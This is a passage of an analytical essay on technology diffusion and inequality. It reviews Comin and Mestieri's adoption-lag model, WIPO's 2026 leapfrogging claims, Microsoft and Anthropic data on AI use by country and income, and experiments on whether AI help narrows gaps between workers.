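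In a 2015 Pew survey, nearly half of smartphone-dependent Americans said they had at some point cancelled or shut off their phone service because they could not afford it. In another Pew survey that year, close to half of those who had used a phone to look for work had trouble with job pages that did not display properly, and 38 percent struggled to enter long pieces of text. Writing a CV on a phone takes longer, and the result is often worse.

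How people pay also changes what they do online. A gigabyte of mobile data plays only an hour or two of ordinary video. Jonathan Donner, who has studied phone use in poor countries for two decades, writes in *Is Compute the New Airtime?* that prepaid users "dip and sip", always aware of how much airtime or data they have left. He calls this the metered mindset and expects it to carry over to AI.

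People on metered plans pay for every page, so they sensibly skip pages that might be useless, whereas on a flat monthly plan another page costs nothing extra. Metering therefore rules out most exploring, such as trying an unfamiliar site, watching a lesson that may be too hard or comparing five sources. People also get better at using the internet by exploring, so metering may hold back the skills that Hargittai and van Dijk found so unequally shared. This argument is plausible but not well established, because people on metered plans are also poorer and less schooled, and few studies separate the effects.

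GSMA's 2024 survey of more than 17,000 people in 15 low- and middle-income countries fits Donner's account. Most mobile internet users went online every day, but often for only one or two activities, usually messaging, social media or entertainment. Many had never heard of some less common uses, and the price of data was a common reason they gave for not doing more.

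## Two centuries of technology adoption across countries

Literacy, calculators, the internet and phones are well-known examples partly because they spread. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) offers a broader test, estimating how 25 major technologies spread through 139 countries over two centuries. They range from the spinning machine of 1779 to the internet, which the paper dates to 1983. Six are cognitive technologies: mail, the telegraph, the telephone, the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet. The rest include steamships, fertiliser, tractors and heart surgery.

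Even this list favours technologies that spread widely. Comin and Mestieri drew it from CHAT, a historical database of 104 technologies, and kept those with good records for both rich and poor countries, including the early years of adoption. A technology that hardly reached poor countries was unlikely to qualify, so the gaps they found are, if anything, probably too small.

### One curve, two numbers

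A simple way to compare countries' use of a technology is to count how many years earlier the United States reached the same level. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) gives the example of Uruguay, which in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States did in 1949. This 41-year lag does not show whether Uruguay got electricity late or used little of it once it had it.

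To separate the two, the later paper fits a curve to the history of each technology in each country. In simplified form, the curve is:

ln(use) = ln(income) + a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

ln is the natural logarithm, and use is either the amount of equipment, such as the number of telephones, or the output made with the technology, such as tonnes of steel. Income is national income, t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. b (steady growth) and c (how sharply the curve bends) are the same for every country, so only D and a (the level of the curve) differ. The full equation also has terms for income per head and for trends shared by groups of countries.

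Comin and Mestieri first estimated b and c from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records. They then estimated the D and a that best fitted each of the other countries. A larger D moves the curve to the right, and a smaller a moves it down.

The paper's trend lines imply that the telephone, invented in 1876, reached a typical Western country after 24 years, in about 1900, and a typical country elsewhere after 44 years, in about 1920. For equipment such as telephones, *c* is close to 1 at the paper's average values, so the last term makes use roughly proportional to the years since arrival. In 1930 the Western country had had telephones for 30 years and the other for 10, a ratio of 3. The ratio fell to 1.4 by 1970 and 1.25 by 2000. The effect of arriving late fades, and a gap that does not fade shows up in *a*.

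Comin and Mestieri adjust a for the older versions of technologies that late adopters tend to use, and rescale it so that the average Western country scores 100 percent. They call the result the intensity of use. For the telephone, it is about 41 percent in the typical non-Western country, and in their model it stays there permanently. Intensity is measured on a productivity scale, so this does not mean 41 telephones for every 100 in the West. In the model, a 1 percent rise in intensity raises the output made with a technology by about 4.6 percent, so at equal incomes the gap in use would be much wider than the gap in intensity.

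The curves account for about 65 percent of the variation that remains after removing shared trends. Comin and Mestieri had data for 1,841 country-technology pairs, but dropped about a third of them because the estimated lag was too imprecise or implied that the technology arrived before it was invented. In most cases where the estimated arrival came before the invention, the records began too late to show the bend in the curve.

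### Earlier arrival, weaker use

The average adoption lag across all countries and technologies was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for spinning machines to 6 for the internet. The table shows what the paper's trend lines imply for technologies invented at different dates. "Western" means 17 rich countries, including Japan, and differences are calculated before rounding.

| Year of invention | Western lag | Lag elsewhere | Difference | Intensity outside the West |
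|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 55% |
| 1876 (telephone) | 24 years | 44 years | 20 years | 41% |
| 1920 | 17 years | 27 years | 10 years | 33% |
| 1973 (mobile phone, PC) | 11 years | 16 years | 4 years | 26% |

Adoption lags have shortened, as Kurzweil said, and they have shortened faster in poor countries than in rich ones. But the intensity of use outside the West fell by about 0.5 percent for each year later that a technology appeared. Poor countries now get new technologies much sooner but use them less, relative to the West, than they used older ones.

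The date of invention explains 41 percent of the variation in non-Western lags but only 11 percent of the variation in intensity, so the trend in lags is much clearer. Comin and Mestieri also considered whether intensity dropped once, around 1860, instead of declining steadily. They preferred the steady decline because it fits better, but a single drop would be less worrying for a technology invented today.

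The paper's introduction gives the average intensity in non-Western countries as 47 percent of the Western level, but that figure is the average of all 1,189 estimates, including 306 for Western countries, which average 100 percent by construction. Without the Western estimates, the non-Western average is about 36 percent.

An earlier paper, *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006), found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. This convergence can coexist with the widening gap. As in the telephone example, countries catch up on each technology as the effect of late arrival fades, but the gap that remains in the end can still be wider for newer technologies.

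### Phones and the internet in the data

The next table gives the paper's averages for the six cognitive technologies. They do not match the previous table because they use the estimates themselves, not points on a trend line, and include Western countries.

| Technology | Invented | Countries | Average lag | Average intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 30 | 46 years | 71% |
| Mail | 1840 | 45 | 43 years | 73% |
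| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 49 years | 34% |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 62 | 14 years | 55% |
| Mobile phone | 1973 | 71 | 14 years | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 42 | 6 years | 47% |

Among these six technologies, intensity was high for mail and the telegraph, lowest for the landline telephone, and in between for the three digital technologies, so it has not declined steadily. The mobile phone had a higher intensity than the landline, which fits its reputation for reaching people who never had landlines, but it was still at about half the Western level. The mix of countries differs from row to row, so small differences mean little.

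*The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence*, a 2014 policy paper by Comin, put internet penetration in the median non-Western country at about a third of the Western level. The average lag of six years is much shorter than the 23 years by which low-income countries trailed rich ones in 2023, according to the ITU, but the two lags measure different things. A country can start using the internet within a few years of its invention and still take decades to get a quarter of its people online. The six-year estimate also covers 42 countries, which leave out most of the poorest.

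### From technology to income

In 1820, average income per head in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world. By 2000 it was 7.2 times as high. To find out how much of this divergence technology could explain, Comin and Mestieri built a growth model in which a technology adds more to output when its versions are newer and people use it more intensively. In the model, the best available technology improves slowly until 1765, when James Watt developed his steam engine, and then fast enough to raise income by 2 percent a year in the long run. They simulated two economies up to 2000, one with the West's adoption lags and intensity of use and the other with those of the rest of the world.

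In the model, differences in how intensively countries used technology account for much more of the 1820 income gap than adoption lags do. The non-Western economy was about 42 years behind, but because income grew by only 0.2 percent a year, that lag made it about 8 percent poorer. Its intensity of use was 55 percent of the Western level, which alone made the Western economy about 2.4 times as rich. Together, the lag and the lower intensity make the Western economy about 2.5 times as rich, somewhat more than the historical estimate.

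In Comin and Mestieri's model, the income gap between countries grew by a factor of 2.95 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in the historical data. From this ratio, they conclude that technology accounts for 75 percent of the divergence. In the nineteenth century, late arrival of technologies and weaker use of them each caused half of the widening. In the twentieth, shorter adoption lags narrowed the gap, but weaker use widened it by more. When they held intensity of use at its pre-industrial level in the model, the income gap in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820.

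The share of the divergence that the paper attributes to technology changed between versions. A preliminary draft, Comin and Mestieri (2013), gave "at least two thirds". The National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from later that year gave 80 percent, which Comin repeated in 2014, but a draft from May 2014, Comin and Mestieri (2014), gave only "the bulk". The 75 percent comes from the accepted manuscript of July 2017. The abstract of the journal version, Comin and Mestieri (2018), gives no percentage.

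Estimates of the share vary partly because of how it is calculated. In the 2017 manuscript, Western countries grew faster than the rest by 0.60 percentage points a year in the model and by 0.75 in the historical data, which gives 80 percent rather than 75. Changing the model's assumptions about the sources of growth moves the factor of 2.95 to between 2.50 and 3.29, or 64 to 84 percent of the divergence by the paper's own method. "Between two-thirds and four-fifths" is a fairer summary than any single figure, but it holds only if the model is roughly right. The model is least accurate for the nineteenth century, when it has Western incomes growing by 0.80 percent a year, compared with a historical estimate of 1.21 percent.

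### Is weak use a cause of poverty or a result?

People in poor countries may use less technology simply because they are poor. The equation allows for this by assuming that use rises in proportion to national income, so intensity measures only what income does not explain. But if demand for technology rises faster than income, some of the effect of poverty would be counted as low intensity. Comin and Mestieri therefore estimated the effect of income instead of assuming it, and found that a 1 percent rise in income raises use by between 1.6 and 2 percent. With this estimate, the gap in intensity still widened, but by 0.44 percent a year instead of 0.50, and the share of the divergence that technology explains fell to 67 percent.

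This answers much of the objection but not all of it, because the income effects are estimated from the history of the United States, Britain and France, and nobody knows whether they hold for a firm in Mali. Intensity is also a residual, so it includes everything specific to one technology in one country, such as taxes, bad roads, and shortages of credit or trained workers. Some of these also result from poverty.

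Comin and Mestieri don't claim to know why intensity of use diverged. They checked whether newer technologies need more capital and found no such pattern. Geography hardly changes, so it cannot explain a growing gap, and the quality of political institutions has converged across countries. Comin suspects the cause is technical knowledge, which people gain by using earlier technologies and studying them at school. He and Mestieri found that countries that led in a sector around 1500 set up schools to teach its skills, and that these schools gave them an advantage with later technologies in the same sector.

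If that is right, a country can rarely skip a stage, because firms learn what to do with a new technology by using the old one. Comin accepts that the mobile phone is the clearest case of leapfrogging, but argues that rich countries found even more uses for it. Kerala's fishermen and M-Pesa's customers needed no earlier technology to benefit from phones, so his argument probably applies better to firms using computers than to people making calls.

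### What the averages leave out

National figures cannot show who within a country uses a technology. Comin and Mestieri's handbook chapter gives the example of card payments per person, which equal the share of people with a card multiplied by the average number of payments each cardholder makes. A country where 10 of every 100 people make 100 payments each has the same number of payments per person as one where all 100 make 10 each, but use is evenly spread only in the second.

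The averages also give every country equal weight, so India counts as much as Botswana. Rapid progress in a few very large countries would hardly move the averages.

Recent technologies such as the internet and mobile phones were still far from fully adopted when the data ended, so the estimates for them are partly forecasts. Comin replies that the method can estimate a country's eventual level of use without observing the whole process. That works if every country's adoption curve bends in the same way, an assumption Comin and Mestieri could not reject in 94 percent of cases. But a short, noisy series rarely leads to rejection even when an assumption is false, so the test is weak evidence for the newest technologies.

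### Has the gap begun to close?

WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reported in February 2026 that the gap in use between rich and developing economies had begun to narrow. Its evidence comes from Fink, Menéndez and Raffo. Their paper, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, applies the same method to 31 technologies, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars, and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. Among technologies invented before 1990, intensity in developing economies was again lower for newer technologies, falling by about 0.3 percent for each later year of invention. Among those invented since, it rose by 1.2 percent for each later year. Fink and colleagues put intensity in developing economies at 110 percent of the rich-country level for 2G, 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G, and call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging.

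The data don't support that conclusion, because Fink and colleagues measured all three networks by the number of people living within reach of a signal, not by the number using one. Most Africans with a mobile internet signal do not use it. The reversal therefore shows that operators built masts quickly in poor countries, but not that people there use the networks as intensively as people in rich countries. The gap remains where the database has a measure closer to use. Fink and colleagues estimate average intensity at 43 percent for mobile phones and 44 percent for the internet, slightly lower than Comin and Mestieri found.

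The sample is also small. All the technologies invented since 1990 are mobile networks, and Fink and colleagues could use only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data. Poor countries are well behind on the newest generation of networks, even in coverage. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), 12 percent of Africans had access to 5G in 2023, compared with 74 percent of Europeans.

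Fink and colleagues' argument from incomes is stronger. They cite research showing that since the mid-1990s poorer countries have on average grown faster than richer ones, reversing the pattern that Comin and Mestieri set out to explain. They do not claim that digital technology caused this. If it did, the gap between rich and poor countries in how much they use the technology should also have narrowed, and we can't tell from coverage figures whether it has.

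The report's opening chapter, WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, cautions that the narrowing may simply reflect features of the newest technologies, such as lower costs and easier scaling. It leaves generative AI out of the estimates because long-run data do not yet exist. WIPO suggests that AI use may also show signs of convergence over time, since AI relies heavily on existing digital infrastructure. Mobile internet could also use existing infrastructure wherever operators had put up masts for calls, but its use still lagged far behind its coverage.

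## Who uses AI chatbots, by country and income

WIPO had no long-run data on generative AI, so the evidence on how evenly it is spreading comes from shorter and rougher records. The two fullest are from companies that sell AI. Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age people who use AI tools, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes figures on where people use Claude and what they use it for. Both firms benefit when people believe that AI is spreading fast, and Microsoft benefits when governments pay for the connections and digital training it recommends. The figures are still useful, and several suggest that AI may not reach everyone equally.

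### The Global North and the Global South

Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It divides the world into a Global North of rich industrial economies, including the United States, Japan, South Korea and Israel, and a Global South that covers most of Africa and Latin America and part of Asia. The figures up to early 2026 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released the figures for the second quarter of 2026 in September, and they appear in a story by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) and in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

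| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) described adoption as growing nearly twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South, and the next report put it at more than twice as fast. Both reports compared gains in percentage points. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew almost equally over the whole series, by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South.

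The steady ratio is some evidence that the South is not merely late, because the ratio should fall if it were, as it did in the logistic example. But four readings over little more than a year cannot settle the question, because the expected fall over that period is small. Had the South moved along the same curve at the North's pace, it would have gone from 13.1 to about 17.0 percent, and the ratio would have dropped to 1.69. The South actually reached 16.2 percent, and the shortfall of 0.8 of a point is probably smaller than the error in the estimates.

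The Global South has not yet reached 22.9 percent, the figure at which the North's series begins. If it keeps adding about three points a year, it will get there in 2028, three years or a little more after the North. That delay is short compared with the internet's, as low-income countries were already 14 years behind when 3 percent of their people were online. But the Global South includes China, India and Brazil, so we can infer little about Mali or Chad from a figure for the whole group. The South also has about four-fifths of the world's working-age people, so roughly two-thirds of all AI users already live there.

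### Faster than the internet

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, with more than 1.2 billion people using AI tools in less than three years. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared adoption in the United States more carefully. In their August 2024 survey, about 39 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI, not quite two years after ChatGPT appeared. They estimate that the internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer about 20 percent after three years.

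A new internet user in 1996 needed a computer, a modem and a phone line, whereas a new ChatGPT user in 2023 needed only the phone or laptop they already had. About 90 percent of people in the Global North were already online, so AI companies could reach nearly everybody there on the first day. Even so, AI use there took about three and a half years from ChatGPT's release to reach 28.8 percent, while internet use in high-income countries took five years to rise from 3 to 27 percent. AI spread faster, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

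The difference may be larger for poor countries. Microsoft estimated AI use in a group of West African countries at 8.7 percent in the first half of 2025. Low-income countries did not reach that share of people online until 2015, two decades after the commercial internet began. However, the two groups of countries only partly overlap, and Microsoft's estimates are weakest for West Africa.

### From Windows logs to a national figure

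Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how Microsoft gets from its own records to a percentage for each country. They start with telemetry, the usage records that Windows computers send back to the company unless the user opts out. From these they can see who visited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and about fifteen other AI services. They leave out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, and then they scale the result up to the population:

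share using AI on a PC = share of Microsoft users who use AI × device factor

share using AI on a phone = share using AI on a PC × ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic

total = PC share + phone share − (PC share × phone share)

The device factor stands for how many people have a PC or tablet. It ranges from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices per working-age person to 1 in the countries with the most. The last line subtracts people who use AI on both kinds of device, assuming that using it on one doesn't make a person more likely to use it on the other.

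Suppose 40 percent of Microsoft users use AI in each of two countries. In the first, the device factor is 0.5 and phones carry as much web traffic as PCs. The estimate is then 20 percent on PCs and 20 percent on phones, or 36 percent in total after subtracting 4 points of overlap. The second country has the fewest PCs, so its factor is 0.1, and phones carry twice as much traffic as PCs. Its estimate is 4 percent on PCs and 8 percent on phones, or just under 12 percent after overlap. The whole threefold gap comes from the scaling, because the same share of Microsoft users use AI in both countries.

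Misra and colleagues chose the minimum of 0.1 because estimates for countries with few computers might otherwise have been unrealistically low. With a minimum of 0.05, the second country's total would be about 6 percent instead of 12. Estimates for the poorest countries therefore depend heavily on this assumption.

Many of those countries also lack a figure of their own. Where Microsoft had too little traffic, Misra and colleagues pooled neighbouring countries and gave each the regional average. Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger are all listed at 8.71 percent, although Nigeria's income per head is two and a half times Niger's. Ethiopia, Burundi and Eritrea are all listed at 6.37 percent.

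In some rich European countries, most users opt out of telemetry, so Misra and colleagues mix each country's own figure with the world average, giving the average more weight when fewer people opt in. If opt-in is half the normal rate, a country measured at 40 percent when the average is 20 percent is recorded as 30 percent. This lowers the estimates for European countries with above-average use, and probably makes the North–South gap look narrower than it is.

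The overall level of use is uncertain too. Microsoft estimated US use at 26.3 percent in the first half of 2025, well below the 39 percent that Bick and colleagues had found in a survey a year earlier. Some respondents had probably tried a chatbot only a few times, and people who answer online surveys may use the internet more than others.

The most important weakness in Microsoft's method for measuring equality is its handling of phones. It assumes that people split their AI use between phones and PCs as they split their web browsing, so if AI use in India or Kenya is growing mainly through phone apps, Microsoft will miss much of the growth. OpenAI's records hint at such growth. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that by May 2025 the number of ChatGPT users was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. At those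 rates, the ratio of use between rich and poor countries would fall steadily. OpenAI also sells AI, and fast growth is easier from a tiny base, but its count includes the phone use that Microsoft only infers.

### Connection and what comes after it

Misra and colleagues thought lack of internet access was the main reason AI use was low in poor countries. Among countries with their own AI-use estimates, they compared the 15 with the lowest internet access to the rest. On average, 9 percent of the working-age population used AI in the 15 countries, against 17 percent in the others. Among people online, the averages were 23 percent and 20 percent. In Pakistan, AI users made up 10 percent of the working-age population and 33 percent of people online.

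In countries where most people are offline, those who are online tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. Comparing internet users in Pakistan with those in Denmark therefore means comparing an elite with nearly a whole population. The next people in Pakistan to get a connection will probably use AI less than those already online, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that new users may differ in this way.

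The denominator, the number of people online, is also uncertain. ITU has since raised its 2025 estimate for low-income countries, and if its figures for these 15 countries were too low by the same proportion, the 23 percent would fall to about 17. The full country table implausibly shows 55 percent of connected people in Burundi using AI, more than in Norway, because it divides a regional average by a very small number of people online.

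Microsoft's report for early 2026 allows a better test because it gives the share of people in each group who have electricity, an internet connection and basic digital skills.

| | Global North | Global South | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% | 1.10 |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% | 1.37 |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% | 1.45 |
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% | 1.79 |

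About 31 percent of internet users in the North use AI, compared with 23 percent in the South. If the South had the North's level of internet access and its internet users kept using AI at their current rate, the ratio of Northern to Southern AI use would fall from 1.79 to about 1.30. Internet access therefore accounts for a little over half of the gap, measured on a ratio scale. Differences in digital skills among internet users add little, and most of the remaining gap is between Northerners and Southerners who have both a connection and the skills. The calculation is rough because the AI figures cover only people of working age and few poor countries collect good data on skills, but it is consistent with the wide usage gap in African mobile internet.

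### Where income predicts little

Misra and colleagues ranked countries by AI use and by GDP per head and found a Spearman correlation of 0.83, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Richer countries therefore strongly tend to use AI more. In January, Anthropic (2026) similarly wrote that GDP per head explains the uneven adoption of Claude across the world well.

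Even when AI use correlates strongly with income across all countries, the correlation can be weak among middle-income countries, where most of the world's people live. Misra and colleagues' table includes twenty countries, from Albania to Peru, with incomes between $5,000 and $10,000 a head. Their AI use ranges from 6 percent in Armenia to 22 percent in Jamaica, and its rank correlation with income is only about 0.2. Narrowing the range of incomes usually weakens a correlation, and a few of these figures, such as Belarus's, may be based on poor data. But AI use also differs widely between countries with nearly the same income. In India, with an income of about $2,500 a head, 14 percent of working-age people used AI, compared with under 5 percent in Cambodia, at $2,400.

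AI use also varies among rich countries. By the second quarter of 2026, 73 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, as did 64 percent in Singapore and about half in Ireland, France and Norway. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranked 21st, at 33 percent.

Language seems to explain part of this. AI use in Japan, where income is about $34,000 a person, was only 17 percent in early 2025, lower than in Colombia. It reached 24.7 percent by the second quarter of 2026, IT之家 reports. Microsoft links the rise to AI models' improved Japanese. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 70 percent in English and 50 percent in Japanese on a standard knowledge test in 2023, and by August 2024 GPT-4o scored 89 and 80 percent. Use in South Korea and Thailand also grew by more than a third between early 2025 and early 2026.

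The evidence is mostly about timing, and Japan's government was promoting AI in the same years. If Microsoft is right, though, AI has an advantage over earlier cognitive technologies. Illiterate adults had to spend years learning to read before they could use books, but a model that is improved in Yoruba becomes useful to Yoruba speakers without any effort on their part. The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers only 14 languages besides English, including Yoruba, Swahili and Bengali, so there is little comparable evidence for the thousands of smaller languages.

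Use also depends on which chatbots are available. The share of people in China who use AI rose from 8 to 20 percent within months of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, free chatbot. China's income, schools and networks had not changed, and the American share stayed at about 25 percent over the same period. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the lack of a good chatbot had limited use there more than price had. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because Microsoft's records for China are incomplete.

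### How much Claude people use

Microsoft's series records only whether a person uses AI, while Anthropic's usage index comes closer to measuring how much. The index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country that uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population scores 1. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia led the June 2026 edition with a score above 6. Australia has about 0.3 percent of the world's working-age people, so it must account for about 2 percent of Claude use. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, the share of Australians using AI was only a little over twice the world average.

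Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per head had, on average, 0.7 percent more Claude use per head. Use therefore rises with income to the power of 0.7, so a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its Claude use per head. Germany's income per head is about 22 times India's, which predicts nearly nine times as much Claude use. In Microsoft's data, 26.5 percent of people in Germany used AI and 14.2 percent in India, less than a twofold gap.

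These figures are compatible if people in poorer countries try AI almost as readily but use it less often or for smaller tasks. Claude is also unusual in that its most common use is programming. Germany has far more programmers per head than India, so the ninefold gap probably overstates the difference for chatbots in general.

A country with a tenth of another's income per person has a fifth of the Claude use per person, and so twice as much use per dollar of GDP. Comin and Mestieri compared use with national income for older technologies, and by that measure poor countries' use of Claude is not weak. That is mildly encouraging for growth, but people gain from their own use of a tool, and the gap per person is wide.

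Anthropic called worldwide use of Claude "persistently uneven" in January 2026, and by March use per head had become somewhat more concentrated in the leading countries. Its September 2025 report had already raised the possibility that the benefits would go mainly to regions that are already rich, "reversing growth convergence seen in recent decades". That outcome depends on Claude making its users more productive and on poorer countries not using other chatbots instead.

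Claude use per person became noticeably more even across American states between two editions of the index, and Anthropic calculated that it would be equal nationwide within two to five years if the trend continued. The states share a language, a currency and fairly similar internet access, so the lack of complements that holds back poor countries matters much less there. The remaining differences come mainly from the work people do, as states with more computing and mathematical professionals use Claude more. The forecast is fragile because it relies on two readings taken a few months apart. Even if Mississippi and Massachusetts reached the same average, use could still be uneven within each state.

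Within poor countries, use is very unequal between occupations. Economists have used five waves of Anthropic's data, from January 2025 to February 2026, to estimate how much labour cost AI saves in each occupation and how concentrated the savings are. On their index, high-income countries average 0.4 to 0.5, while developing countries score close to 1, with almost all the savings in a small group of professional jobs. Concentration is declining in many countries. Claude's popularity with programmers probably raises the index everywhere, but hardly enough to explain a difference this large. As with card payments, the same national total can come from many people or from a few offices in the capital.

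### Americans by schooling and job

The gap in chatbot use within a rich country can be wider than the gap between the Global North and South. In early 2024, Pew found that 37 percent of American adults with a postgraduate degree had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 12 percent of those with no more than a high-school education. A year later the figures were 52 and 18 percent. The gap grew from 25 to 34 percentage points while the ratio fell from 3.1 to 2.9, as usually happens early in adoption.

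Work accounts for some of the difference. Bick and colleagues found that about 40 percent of employed graduates used generative AI at work, twice the share among workers without a degree. Gallup reported in 2025 that 27 percent of white-collar employees used AI at work several times a week or more, up 12 percentage points in a year. Among production and front-line workers the figure was 9 percent, slightly lower than in 2023. A warehouse worker may have the same phone as an accountant, but has fewer tasks at work that a chatbot can help with. Cheaper AI does not change that, though better robots or voice tools might.

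Household income also seems to affect what people use AI for, at least among teenagers. In a Pew survey from late 2025, 62 percent of teenagers in households earning $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with 52 percent in poorer households, a small gap for a technology three years old. Character.ai, an app for talking to invented characters, had the opposite pattern, with 7 percent in the richer households and 14 percent in the poorer ones. This resembles the Dutch finding that better-educated people did more of the online activities that bring later benefits, although some teenagers may benefit from talking to an invented character, and many others use ChatGPT to avoid homework.

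### Does practice help?

For its March report, Anthropic (2026) studied one million Claude conversations from 5 to 12 February, some from the chatbot and some from software that connects to Claude directly. According to The Decoder's summary, people who have used Claude for longer get better results from it, which could widen existing inequalities.

Experienced users may do better because they have learned what to ask for, what context to supply and when to distrust the answer. But the comparison is between people who started at different times, and early users of a new AI tool are often programmers or enthusiasts who would have done well from the first day.

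People who get poor results also tend to give up. Suppose a hundred people start using a chatbot, and half succeed in 60 percent of their conversations and half in 40 percent, so the average is 50 percent. If 40 of the stronger users and 20 of the weaker ones remain six months later, the average among them is about 53 percent, although nobody has improved. Controlling for task type or country would not remove this effect. Researchers would need to follow the same people from their first conversation, including those who leave.

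If practice does help, the effect of starting late depends on how long people keep improving. If most people learn to use a chatbot well within a few weeks, then someone in Ghana who starts three years after someone in Norway will soon catch up. If skill keeps building, or if the tools change so often that only regular users keep up, the late starter will still be behind long after the two countries have the same share of people using AI.

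## Whether AI help narrows the gaps between its users

Anthropic found that long-standing users get better results from Claude, but users chose when to start, so early and late starters may differ in other ways. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning the tool at random. In most experiments since 2023, weaker performers gained more from AI than stronger ones. Earlier computing often had the opposite effect. In Norway, for example, broadband raised graduates' wages and slightly lowered those of other workers.

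### Where weaker performers gained most

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each completed two short writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email. For the second task, half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the texts on a seven-point scale without knowing who had used AI.

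On the second task, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and those offered it took 11 minutes less and got better grades. First grades also predicted second grades less well in the group offered ChatGPT, where the correlation between them was 0.14, compared with 0.41 in the group without it. With ChatGPT, people with low first grades gained one or two points, people with high first grades kept them, and everyone saved about ten minutes.

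Most of the professionals seem to have let ChatGPT write the text. A third of the group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who said they had edited it worked for only about three minutes after pasting it in, and longer editing didn't bring higher grades. Their texts also scored no better than raw ChatGPT output. The experiment therefore shows that ChatGPT wrote better than the weaker professionals, not that it made them better writers. The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they required no fact-checking or knowledge of a particular company.

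Better evidence comes from a real job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 customer support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. From late 2020, their employer gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant solved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 percent more, while the rate among the most skilled fifth did not measurably change. Workers with the assistant performed as well after two months in the job as others did after more than six.

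The company introduced the assistant in stages, as trainers became available, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker's record before and after getting it with the records of workers who did not have it yet. A small randomised pilot gave similar results. They also found little sign that the weakest workers had just had a bad spell and would have recovered anyway.

The same worry applies with more force to the best-known study of consultants. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, report an experiment from 2023 with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. About half of them worked on 18 tasks around launching a new shoe, from proposing ideas to writing a press release. Graders scored the work of those with GPT-4 about 30 percent higher than the work of those without it. Everyone had also taken an initial test without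 AI. Compared with that test, the weaker half improved by about 43 percent and the stronger half by about 17 percent, according to the figures cited by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

These two percentages probably overstate the narrowing, because they describe only the consultants who got GPT-4. Some people in the weaker half had done badly on the day and would have scored better the next time without any help. Across the experiment, a consultant who scored one point higher on the initial test scored only about 0.17 points higher on the main tasks, so the test was a weak guide to lasting skill. GPT-4 may also have weakened the link between the two scores. Given the other studies, weaker consultants probably still gained more, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

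### What the assistant passes on

To spread the habits of the best staff, the company that built the support workers' assistant trained it on past chats, labelled by how quickly and successfully they ended, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good support workers ask more questions before they offer a solution and reassure customers without talking down to them. These habits are hard to write into a manual, but a model can pick them up from examples. After the assistant was introduced, the messages of low-skilled workers became more like those of high-skilled ones.

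This also explains why the best workers gained so little, since the suggestions mostly repeated what they already did. Their customers were slightly less satisfied than before, perhaps because accepting an adequate suggestion takes less effort than thinking of a better one. Yet the best workers followed the suggestions more and more over time. If they stop coming up with their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from.

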